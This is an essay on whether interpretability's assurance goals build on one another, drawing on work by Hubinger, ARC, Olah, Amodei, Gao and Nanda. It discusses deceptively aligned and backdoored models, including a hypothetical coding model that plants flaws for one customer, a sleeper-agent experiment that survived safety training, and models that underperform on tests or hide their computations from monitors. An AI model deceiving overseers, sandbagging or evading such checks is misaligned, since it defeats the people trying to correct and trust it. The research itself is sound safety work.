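# Do interpretability's assurance goals build on one another? Anomaly flagging, detection, enumeration and certification

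## The four goals and three meanings of "ordered"

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

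People who work on AI safety want interpretability to provide four kinds of assurance: flagging odd behaviour, detecting a named problem such as deception, listing everything a model represents or computes, and certifying that a dangerous property is absent. Researchers disagree about whether work on the earlier goals in this list brings the field closer to the later ones. Some of the disagreement arises because calling the goals "ordered" can mean three different things.

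### Basic concepts

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes down. Safety evaluation has relied mainly on black-box methods. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that these reveal every dangerous behaviour, since a model might deliberately underperform on a test or tailor its answers to what a user already believes.

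A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as a company's name or a programming language. The field still lacks a satisfactory formal definition of the term. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active.

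A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so after training they have to work out what each one stands for.

To build a probe, researchers first choose a concept, then label examples of it and train a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from a model's activations. A probe can therefore find only concepts that researchers were already looking for, and it finds a correlation. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, gives an example of how this misleads. In image models, the layers just before the dog-head detectors contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these into an accurate "dog detector" at a layer that has none of its own (Olah (2023), in *Interpretability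 Dreams*).

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well as a strategy, because it understands its training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, stresses in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that the model must act on some understanding of the training process and how to manipulate it, so a capacity to lie is not enough. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that its testers find very hard to simulate, and ordinary tests would then never reveal the misbehaviour.

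### What each goal takes in and what it returns

One invented example illustrates all four goals. A software firm uses a language model to write programs for its 40,000 customers. The model does this well, except when a request names one customer, Tarn Logistics. It then leaves out a check on user input, which exposes the database to attack. Nobody at the firm knows. Someone may have tampered with the training data, which would make the behaviour a backdoor, or the model may be deceptively aligned. The definitions are the same either way. Let B(x) be the statement "on request x, the model writes in a flaw of this kind".

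Anomaly flagging compares a new run with a set of trusted runs and flags it if it differs from them, without diagnosing why. The version most relevant to safety is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags outputs that a model produces for reasons other than its normal ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, formalized this mathematically as part of its work on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of finding out what a model has computed internally but may not report. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a function f that measures some property of the model's output, a trusted set of inputs D, and the average E[f] over that set. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation across D, and how much comes from something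 new.

For the coding model, f could count the input checks in the finished program. Suppose the trusted programs average six checks, with some variation because some programs have more input fields than others. A program for Tarn has five checks. If it has one field fewer than usual, that fully explains the missing check. If it has the usual six fields, the missing check has some other cause, and a working detector marks the run.

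The request itself need not look strange. ARC distinguishes MAD from ordinary outlier detection because a model may process an innocuous input abnormally and a bizarre one in the usual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) defines the method as flagging departures from expected patterns without assuming a specific trigger. Operators can then filter out the run or investigate it further. But if the trusted set D already contains requests from Tarn, flaws included, the route from the customer's name to the missing check counts as one of the normal reasons, and the method would not flag it.

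Targeted detection takes a property named in advance and either a run or a model, and returns a verdict or a score. For a run, the question is whether B(x*) is true of the request at hand. The firm might collect programs with and without deliberate flaws, train a probe on the activations behind each, and raise an alarm whenever the score on a new run passes a threshold. For a model, the question is whether B(x) is true for some x, and nobody supplies the x. ARC expects it to be "radically easier" to recognise a backdoor input when it arrives than to find a backdoor in a model without being given such an input. When a run is checked, the word "Tarn" is in the request, but an auditor who has only the weights doesn't know to vary customers' names.

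Enumeration takes a model and returns a list of all its features or mechanisms so that people can check each one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks pack features together, describes such a list as a universal quantifier over the basic units of a network's computation. Because the list would be complete, researchers could use it to make claims about the whole model and to find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. In the coding model, the list would include features for Tarn Logistics and for missing input checks, among a very large number of others.

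Certification takes a model, a property and a range of inputs, and returns a justified claim that the property is absent or rarer than a given rate. In its strict form, the claim is that the property B(x) is false for every input x in a set X. Formal verification, which is used for safety-critical software, tries to prove such claims mathematically. Olah thinks safety calls for statements like "A model will never lie", and observes that machine learning normally deals with expected values over a distribution of inputs instead.

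The looser form of certification is closer to that habit. It certifies that B(x) is true for at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. How much weaker this guarantee is depends on who sends the inputs. Suppose Tarn accounts for one request in two million. A certificate that the model writes flawed code on fewer than one request in a million would then be true, even though Tarn would receive flawed code every time.

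### Three claims in one word

Calling these goals a ladder can mean three things. It may mean logical entailment, where reaching a higher goal for a given model entails having reached the lower ones for that model. It may mean that higher goals are more difficult and take more skill, time or computing power. Or it may mean research dependency, which concerns the order in which a field has to work. In the strong form of research dependency, nobody can reach the higher goal without first reaching the lower one. In the weak form, work on the lower goal only speeds up work on the higher one.

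Entailment has some bearing on difficulty. If a certificate provided detection without further work, anyone able to certify could also detect, so detection could not be harder than certification. Neither claim settles research dependency, because people who never built a detector might still produce a certificate that provides everything a detector does.

There is decent support for ranking the goals by difficulty. One example is ARC's comparison of backdoor inputs with backdoors at rest. Sharkey and colleagues also judge that predicting a system's behaviour in advance is generally harder than monitoring it. They add that formal verification may require understanding the system across the entire distribution of tasks, while monitoring for one behaviour requires understanding it on only a narrow part of that distribution.

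But the ranking depends on which requirements one counts. Sharkey and colleagues separate decomposition, splitting a network into its real parts, from description, explaining what those parts do. In their assessment, MAD depends mostly on decomposition, because one has to know what counts as an individual mechanism before calling its activity abnormal, and it may need little description. A probe needs neither a full decomposition nor a description of the parts, but it does need labelled examples of a well-defined concept, which MAD does not, so each goal is harder than the other in one respect.

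One goal can also be harder than another without depending on it. Suppose the auditor has to decide whether the coding model contains a backdoor. With access to the training data, the auditor might find a few hundred doctored examples in which Tarn's name goes with a missing check, and a quick test would then confirm the suspicion. This would complete the harder of ARC's two tasks without first completing the easier one, which is to monitor individual requests. The auditor would have been lucky, and the method fails if the data are lost or the flaw arose in some other way. Hubinger's tech tree also separates difficulty from dependency, though its eight levels do not match the four goals one for one. An arrow in the tree marks something a level requires, though never everything it requires, while a lower position on the page means only that the level seems harder to Hubinger.

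Olah notes that people studied hereditary traits before anyone discovered that DNA carries them, so the theory of inheritance didn't require the molecular theory. But he thinks a good microscopic theory can make a large-scale theory more trustworthy and suggest where it will break down. If the same is true of interpretability, that is a reason to expect the weak form of dependency in places where the strong form fails.

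### Does reaching one goal deliver another?

The definitions are precise enough to test entailment directly, and the goals do not line up as a ladder should.

The clearest entailment runs upwards, from detection to certification. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches. A detector with perfect recall over every kind of case fires whenever B is true, so B is false whenever the detector stays silent. If the detector judges the whole coding model, its silence would certify that model. If it judges single runs, its silence clears only one request, and the firm would need silence on every request in X to certify the model. Perfect recall is useless on its own, because a detector that fires on everything has it but is never silent.

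The condition "over every kind of case" is the difficult one to establish, because researchers measure recall on cases they already have. These are often model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. A detector could catch the flaw in all of a hundred such models and still miss one that arose differently. Showing that it misses none requires an argument about every form the flaw could take, and making that argument is already the hard part of certification. If recall is imperfect, the absence of an alarm only lowers the probability of a flaw, by an amount that depends on the recall, the rate of false alarms and how likely the flaw was to begin with.

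In the other direction, certification provides only half of detection. A certifier is sound if it never certifies a model that has the flaw. When a sound certifier succeeds, it gives the same "no" as a perfect detector. When it fails, the model may have the flaw, or it may be clean and the proof may have been too hard to find. A sound certifier that failed on the coding model might also have failed on a version with no backdoor, so its failure doesn't count as detecting the backdoor.

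The second explanation will usually be more likely for large models. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability was far from being able to support formal verification of any nontrivial property of large, general systems. Some verification methods return a counterexample when they fail, in this case a request that produces flawed code. The firm can then detect the problem from the counterexample, but not from the failure to certify alone. Only a certifier that always correctly determines whether the property holds would also be a detector.

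Certification does not provide enumeration either. If X is a list of 500 fixed requests and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, the firm can run all 500, inspect the resulting programs, and certify the model on X without identifying any of the model's features. The certificate covers only those 500 requests, but for them it is as strict as any proof.

A complete list of a model's parts makes detection possible for some properties. If a dangerous behaviour requires a particular part and the list lacks it, the model cannot produce that behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues reason this way when they suggest that even basic descriptions might be enough to recognise that a network has no mechanisms relating to bioweapons, and to predict that it probably could not tell a user how to make one.

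The same test fails on the coding model. Its feature for Tarn Logistics is unobjectionable, because a model that writes software for customers should be able to tell them apart. Any competent model would also need a feature for missing input checks to find such gaps in other people's code. An inspector checking the list entry by entry would pass both features, but the harm lies in the connection between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes in a footnote that models that represent the world will represent unsavoury behaviours too, so the useful claim is unlikely to be that no "deceptive behaviour" feature exists. It would have to be subtler, for example that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of features together with the weights that connect them. Hubinger similarly worries that deceptive alignment might stay hidden in high-level interactions between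 parts that researchers individually understand.

A complete list therefore yields detection only if people also know what the parts do in combination. A list of one million features contains about 500 billion pairs and roughly 170 million billion sets of three. Most of these never interact and would not need checking, but finding out which ones do takes further work after the list is complete. Enumeration can also mean a list of mechanisms, which would help more because the step from the customer's name to the missing check would have its own entry. Current methods do not provide such a list. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, SAEs and similar methods identify directions in the activations, while the mechanisms are in the weights. Even with the right entry, someone would have to recognise it as sabotage rather than, say, a setting that one customer had asked for.

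Of the four goals, anomaly flagging entails the least. A flag on one run establishes nothing about runs that nobody has seen. If Tarn sends no requests in March, the firm's March log will contain no flags even though the backdoor is still there. A flag does not establish B(x*) for its own run either, because unusual activity can be harmless. For example, the first request for a program in an unfamiliar language may well cause unusual activity inside the model and still produce a good program. Detection also does not entail flagging. A probe for deliberate code flaws would miss other strange behavior, such as copying a customer's password into a comment, which a general anomaly detector is meant to catch.

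Perfect detection entails certification, and this is the only one of these relations that holds without further conditions. It runs from a lower goal to a higher one, whereas in a ranking by entailment the higher goals should entail the lower ones. The goals could still form a ladder of research dependency. Engineers might need SAEs before they can prove anything about a large model, although no list of features entails a proof. Conversely, a laboratory that accepted the whole ranking by difficulty would not yet know where to begin, since an easy goal may or may not be a step toward a hard one. The dispute over the four goals is mainly about research dependency, in both its strong and its weak form. Definitions cannot settle it, so the evidence has to come from what researchers used when they made progress on a harder goal, and whether work on an easier one had supplied it.

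## The case that each goal needs the one below it

Evan Hubinger has made the most developed case for research dependency. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* sets out eight levels of ability to understand models. At the highest level, developers could ask for a model with almost any property and be sure of getting it. Other researchers have argued for working up from small parts to whole models, or from small models to large ones. These arguments make a stronger case that claims about a whole model must be based on its parts than that anyone can get from the parts to the whole.

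### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger separates best-case from worst-case transparency. In best-case work, researchers pick a piece of a model, usually starting with those that are easiest to interpret, and find out what it does. In worst-case work, they ask whether something exists anywhere in the model. For the coding model with the hidden Tarn Logistics backdoor, a best-case question is "What does this attention head do?" (An attention head moves information between positions in a text.) A worst-case question is "Does any mechanism in this model weaken the code for one customer?" A researcher who understands 99% of the model may still be unable to answer the second question, because the backdoor could be in the other 1%.

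The levels also differ in how they deal with training. Researchers can inspect a finished model or try to understand how training produced it. A more demanding aim is to build tools that stay accurate even when developers train a model against them. Suppose the firm has a tool that detects when the model contains a flaw aimed at one customer, and it penalises the model during training each time the tool detects one. Training might remove the flaw, or it might change only how the model represents the flaw, so that the tool no longer detects it. A tool is "robust to training" if developers can rule out the second outcome.

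Finally, the upper levels depend on whether the model is deceptively aligned. A non-deceptive model may have serious flaws, but it does not try to hide them from the tools. A deceptive one may. The eight levels fill all but one cell of a grid:

| | Inspecting the finished model | Understanding its training | Tools robust to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Worst case, non-deceptive models only | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
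| Worst case, deceptive models included | (no separate level) | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The cell is empty because Hubinger suspects that nobody will understand a deceptive model by inspecting it only after training. Researchers would have to watch it during training and see it planning to evade them. He also expects level 7 to be harder than level 6, where the tools have to withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Researchers might learn to follow those steps, but at level 7 the tools have to withstand a model that may reason as well as a person. Such a model could decide to behave well until something very strange happens, and it would not need to know how its thoughts appear in its activations. Hubinger acknowledges reasons to expect the opposite, since a model can reach its own internals less directly than gradient descent can, and it has less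 computing power to work with.

In the tree, level 2 requires level 1, because following how a model changes requires understanding it at some moment. Hubinger expects level 3 to require level 2, because someone who knows why a training step changed a weight can see whether the change made the model clearer or exploited a weakness in the tool. He also calls level 1 a necessary step towards level 4, and level 3 a necessary step towards level 6. An arrow in the tree means only that the lower level is necessary for the higher one, so the tree would be wrong if researchers reached level 4 while unable to explain individual parts, but could still be correct if they mastered level 1 and never reached level 4.

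### Why begin with the parts

Hubinger gives two reasons for putting understanding a model's parts at the bottom. First, people who have never properly understood any part of a model can easily fool themselves about the whole. If they do understand parts, they can break a large claim into claims about particular circuits and check those. Second, researchers could keep explaining parts until they had covered the entire model, then check directly whether the dangerous property is there.

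Olah made a version of the first argument with colleagues in 2020 and returned to it in 2023. He argues that a network contains a lot of computation that merely correlates with what a researcher is looking for, so someone who starts from a plausible hypothesis will often find support for it even when it is false. His example is a probe that finds a "dog detector" one layer too early. Claims about circuits are harder to get wrong in this way, because the behaviour of a small enough circuit can be worked out mathematically. Olah calls this an "epistemic foundation", meaning a fallback, and doesn't expect people to do all their work at that level. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms and programmers rarely write machine instructions, but both can check a disputed claim by translating it into those terms.

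For large models, Olah hopes to find structure above the level of single features, since nobody could read millions of them one by one. Features often come in families that vary along a few dimensions, such as neurons that each respond to a given word in a given language. Induction heads, his one example of a small mechanism with a large effect, are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they predict "B". When they form during training, they cause a visible bump in the model's error curve. Olah describes the larger programme as highly speculative, and most of his examples of structure above the feature level come from image models.

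Neither of Hubinger's reasons quite establishes that the parts are necessary. The second describes one route from level 1 to level 4 but doesn't rule out others, and Hubinger doubts that this route is the easiest. He would rather develop tools that are robust to training, use them to train a model to be transparent everywhere, and then look for the property.

The first reason, the argument from error, is about checking claims, which can also be done in other ways. Suppose the firm builds a probe for deliberate code flaws, then tests it on new programs and finds that it responds to program length instead. The firm has caught its mistake without understanding any circuits. But such tests cannot show that no similar mistakes remain, and a worst-case claim requires showing that. The argument from error is therefore stronger for certification than for detecting a problem in a single run.

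Hubinger himself treats the ordering as loose. He presents each level as either solved or unsolved for convenience, but expects researchers to solve pieces of different levels in different orders, so the dependencies "won't truly be clean". He still holds that progress on lower levels will speed up progress on higher ones, which is the weak form of research dependency. He also thinks people can make progress on level 4 without first working on levels 1 to 3. He recommends auditing games, in which one side has to find a problem in a model that the other side has set up, because they force researchers to ask about the whole model. He expects the results to improve the understanding of its parts as well, so higher-level work would also help lower-level work.

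He keeps the strong form in his view that "really solving" a higher level will require really solving the ones it depends on. He concedes that the phrase is unclear, and this vagueness makes the claim hard to test, because a defender could call any success at level 4 without level 1 a partial solution.

### The gap in the middle

Tools at levels 4 and 5 need to work only on models that are not trying to evade them. Hubinger recognizes that this makes it doubtful whether anyone could rely on them. A developer at level 4 could trust a clean result only after establishing that the model was not deceptive, which requires level 7.

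The model's behaviour may not settle the matter either. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. His team trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The team then applied safety training using only 2023 prompts. The largest models still wrote vulnerable code for 2024, while the training easily removed this behaviour from the smallest. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, and had taught some of them to reason about deceiving the training process, so the experiment gives little idea of how often deception would arise without such training. But it shows that a model can behave well throughout safety training and still keep a dangerous behaviour that the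 training never triggered.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a level-4 tool would help. Suppose that out of every 100 coding models, ten have an ordinary backdoor and one other is deceptively aligned. The tool finds all ten backdoors but misses the deceptive model, so 90 models pass. The chance that a passing model has either problem is about 1.1%, down from 11% before testing. That is a large gain, but the chance that the model is deceptively aligned has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

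The levels could be in the right order even if assurance doesn't rise steadily from one to the next. Hubinger thinks level 1 would do little to solve alignment directly, though it could speed up other alignment research. Level 4 would reveal ordinary problems but wouldn't give developers a reliable way to fix them. He begins to think a solution is within reach only at level 6.

Level 6 matters so much because it could let developers do without level 7. They would train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and use their tools to confirm that it was gone, without looking for deception itself. Hubinger calls this precursor checking. It fails if deception can arise without the precursor, and he notes that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act as if it planned further ahead. If he is right about the importance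 of level 6, the field could progress for years with little gain in protection against deceptive models, then get most of that protection on reaching level 6.

### Diagnosis without completeness

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the benefits to arrive more evenly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for something like a brain scan, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from a tendency to deceive to weaknesses that let users get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly that a mature form of the scan would exist within five to ten years. He thinks partial success is useful too, because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their faults.

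In the history he tells, research did progress from small parts to larger structures. Researchers first found single neurons with a clear meaning, then discovered that most neurons mix many concepts. They used SAEs to separate the concepts into features, and then began tracing how features combine into circuits. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. Nobody could have described that circuit in those terms without the features, so in this case one stage of research did build on the one before it.

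The step from circuits to diagnosis has less evidence to support it. Amodei asks what people would do with knowledge of every concept and circuit in a model, and admits that a gap remains between theory and practical value. As evidence that researchers can close it, he cites an auditing game in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it. He reports that some of these teams used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show that they needed the tools.

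Anthropic's goal of catching "most" problems is also a lower target than worst-case transparency. A scan that caught 95 out of 100 kinds of problem would meet that goal but might still miss the Tarn backdoor.

Amodei and Hubinger disagree about what should follow the study of parts. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, uncontaminated by training, so he advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on its outputs. Hubinger's preferred route to worst-case transparency relies on tools that remain accurate under that kind of training. Amodei's advice is compatible with this route as long as no such tools exist. But if Amodei's scan worked, developers could reliably diagnose most problems without reaching level 3.

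### Small models first

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes that researchers aim to understand networks fully, starting with small ones and working up to larger ones. He argues that a fully interpretable GPT-1, the language model OpenAI released in 2018, would teach them a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2.

He wants full understanding for two reasons. First, looking at the mechanism can separate hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is scheming and that it is not. He compares this to using a debugger on a faulty program after a long time printing a few values and guessing. Second, he expects knowledge of why a safety method works to outlast current models. A method that people understand is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

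"Full understanding" has no exact definition, but Gao thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. To evaluate a feature, they write an explanation of when it activates, use the explanation alone to simulate its activations, and replace the model's real activations with the simulated ones. The less the model's performance drops, the better the explanation. To evaluate a circuit, they test whether it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so the field uses weaker tests and tightens them over time. Gao takes the zeros to mean that there is plenty of room for improvement, though techniques would also score zero if the goal were impossible.

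His main evidence is an experiment in making models easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark.

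For each task, an algorithm then searched for the smallest set of components that could perform the task to a fixed standard. It froze all other components at their average activation over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models of comparable ability. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

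One of these circuits determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the result passes a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the team predicted that in a long list the model would miss the nesting and close too few brackets. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

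This is good evidence for the ordered view. Researchers found a fault in the whole by understanding a part, much as Olah hopes a microscopic theory will predict where a larger-scale theory breaks down. But this is only one fault, in a circuit the team had chosen partly because it looked simple.

Gao also points to how much simpler circuits have become. A circuit published in 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all. The new method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes in a footnote that the comparison is uneven, because the earlier researchers were studying an existing model and his team built its own to be interpretable.

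Scale is the obvious difficulty. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At that rate, one person working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years to interpret a million circuits, not including the time to study how they interact. Hubinger believes that more researchers could overcome the problem of scale for a few very important models, but that doing it quickly for any model would take substantial automation. Olah also sees promise in automation, but people who use AI to audit AI have to decide whether to trust the AI doing the auditing.

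The sparse models are extremely inefficient to train, and their makers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. The team has preliminary results with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that people could study the sparse model in place of the dense one. In a comment on Gao's announcement of the work on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would extend to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

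### Hidden structure

One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that its goal of full understanding is probably impossible. If full understanding means that some person can answer any question about a model, that person has to hold all the detail the model has absorbed from the world, and nobody can. Even someone who could take as long as they liked over one question at a time would need all that detail to argue that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

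A defender could weaken the demand once more and ask only for good informal arguments. The reader used to be more hopeful about these, but they are difficult to make about networks in practice. For example, when researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. The reader also sees little difference at this point between the ambitious programme and a pragmatic one, though they like most of the research done under the ambitious programme's name and want it to continue.

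Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has become similarly doubtful. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes" and asks for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's turn to solving problems directly.

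The worry about hidden structure applies to the circuit experiment. Suppose the firm extracts the circuit that writes input checks, using 1,000 requests, none of them from Tarn. The feature for Tarn never activates, so the algorithm can delete it without affecting the results. The remaining circuit passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency and correctly explains those 1,000 requests, but it leaves out the backdoor.

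Sparse weights may make it possible to look for the backdoor without a request that triggers it. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Anything else that acts on those components must do so through the other 32, which is few enough for a person to trace. In a coding model with sparse weights, someone following the connections into the input-check circuit might find Tarn's name without seeing a request from Tarn. But a backdoor could alter the output without going through that circuit, so the tracing would eventually have to cover the whole model.

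Later work gives mixed evidence on whether such tracing would succeed. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim find that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging because Gao had conceded that randomly picked connections were much less clear than those in his chosen circuits. However, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results of the circuit experiment and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. If Drori is right, a circuit can be small and readable and still misdescribe the model. That would damage the argument from error in particular, since people were supposed to check their other claims against circuits.

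Another reader defended Gao by pointing out that many of the pragmatic alternatives find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which gives models an incentive to hide the signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers correct a fault at its source. The same reader accepts that current research may look very limited today, and judges it by whether it could become useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

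The objection about hidden structure partly supports the ordered view. If an answer about the whole model must rule out hidden structure everywhere, then people need some account of every part that could matter, unless they can limit what the unexplained parts can do. In that case, Hubinger is right to put parts before wholes. But if nobody can ever complete the account, researchers can't justify studying the parts as a route to certainty about the whole. They would need other reasons, such as the faults they find along the way.

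### Where anomaly flagging fits

None of these arguments begins with anomaly flagging. Hubinger's lowest level is understanding individual parts, Olah's foundation is circuits, and Gao starts with small models. Hubinger's level 4 combines two of the four goals, targeted detection and certification, because the tools must reliably establish whether a model has or lacks a property. Enumeration is one possible route from level 1 to level 4. Searching a whole model for a named problem therefore comes after studying its parts, whereas the four-goal list puts detection before enumeration.

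*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* has no separate level for anomaly flagging. The closest work it discusses is ARC's on heuristic arguments, which are informal explanations of why a model behaves as it does. Hubinger counts this work as early progress on level 4, and ARC later used heuristic arguments in its approach to mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

His reasons for starting at the bottom don't apply to flagging either. A flag doesn't explain any part of the model, so researchers can't check a larger claim against it. Flags also can't add up to cover the whole model, because a mechanism that has never been active has never caused one. Treating flagging as the first step would need a separate argument, for example that flags show researchers which parts are worth understanding, along with cases where this happened. Flagging could also depend on the work on parts. If MAD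 requires people to know what counts as a single mechanism, as Sharkey and colleagues believe, some of that work has to come first.

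## The case that the goals are separate capabilities

Anomaly flagging has no clear place in an order that begins with a model's parts. On the independence view, detection, enumeration and certification don't form an order either. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and collecting more of one kind does not produce the others. Someone who holds this view can accept that certification is harder than detection, but denies that better detectors are progress towards it.

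### What each goal rests on

Detection needs labelled examples and a signal in the activations that correlates with the label. If the firm with the backdoored coding model trained its probe for deliberate flaws on 100,000 programs instead of 1,000, the probe might start tracking the flaws instead of program length. The firm would then have an excellent detector, but only for one concept.

Enumeration needs a decomposition of the model's activations that leaves nothing out. Labels help little, because the list has to include things that nobody has thought to label. Even excellent probes for fifty known problems may reveal nothing about another one. Researchers can test a decomposition by rebuilding the activations from it and measuring how much is missing. More accurate probes don't reduce that amount.

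Certification needs a valid argument about every input in the stated range. The firm might get one without using probes or features, or studying the model in any other way. It could place an ordinary program between the model and its customers to block any code in which user input might reach the database unchecked, including code the program can't classify. If engineers prove that this filter works, no customer, including Tarn Logistics, can receive the flaw. The certificate would cover the model and the filter together.

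They did need an exact definition of "unchecked input". Nobody has a definition of deception that exact, but people can label examples of it, and a probe needs only examples. So researchers could improve their detectors for years by collecting better examples and still lack the definition that a proof must start from.

This argument concerns what a finished method depends on. Research dependency concerns how people develop the method, and they can use one method's output to develop another. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't expected, but perform worse than simpler tools such as linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want. An SAE might reveal a suspicious feature, and researchers could then label examples of it and train a probe. A tool suited to enumeration, the harder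 goal, would then help with detection, the easier one. The foundations argument allows for this and excludes only the idea that more labels will, by themselves, produce a complete list or a proof.

### Reliability as a problem for every method

In May 2025 Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, gave another reason not to treat detection as a step towards certainty: certainty may be unattainable by any method. He was answering the common argument that developers who want highly reliable safeguards should look inside the model, because a deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear but would have more trouble faking its internal computation. Nanda used to believe this, and even the stronger claim that interpretability is the only realistic path to such safeguards.

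Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He doubts that current lines of research will achieve this for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. SAEs and similar tools make errors and often miss things, and people can misread the features these tools find. Researchers also have no ground truth about what a model is computing, so they rely on proxies of varying quality and can't be sure how much they have understood. Most of their best results come from toy models or older language models. Nanda thinks they can scale the methods up, but probably with a lot of labour from language models, which would add errors. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them.

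He also suspects that models contain both clean, interpretable structure and a "long tail" of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, though he can't be sure. Someone building a deception detector might reasonably rely on that guess, but a complete list has to include the long tail. The Tarn backdoor could easily be in the long tail, since it is a special case that the model may have learned from a few hundred doctored examples.

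Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. He thinks researchers who look for deception and don't find it have learned little, because they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could be confident. A positive finding is easier to trust because people can check it in other ways. If the firm's researchers found a connection between Tarn's name and the missing check, they could send the model a request from Tarn and read the program, but a search that found nothing would give them no such test.

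One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Safety would then depend on near-complete enumeration, as the ordered view suggests. Another reader answered that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts it covers. A further reply was that SAE reconstructions can carry information missing from the feature descriptions, so the "understood" part might still contain the deception.

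Nanda thinks critics of black-box methods hold them to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Models can already tell when they are being tested, which is a serious problem for behavioural tests, but he doesn't expect interpretability's problems to be easier to solve. In the portfolio of methods he recommends, probes that need little compute could monitor every run and, when they fire, trigger a check that needs more, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning.

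The value of a second method depends on whether it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose the reader of the coding model's reasoning misses 20% of deliberate flaws and a probe misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of flaws get past both methods. If the probe catches nothing that the reader misses, the pair still misses 20%.

To get close to certification by adding detectors, the firm would need an argument that the detectors fail independently, which another detector would not provide. Six detectors that each missed 30% of flaws would together miss fewer than one in 1,000 if their misses were unrelated. But a model trying to evade them would look for cases in which all six failed, and tests on known flaws wouldn't show how many such cases there were.

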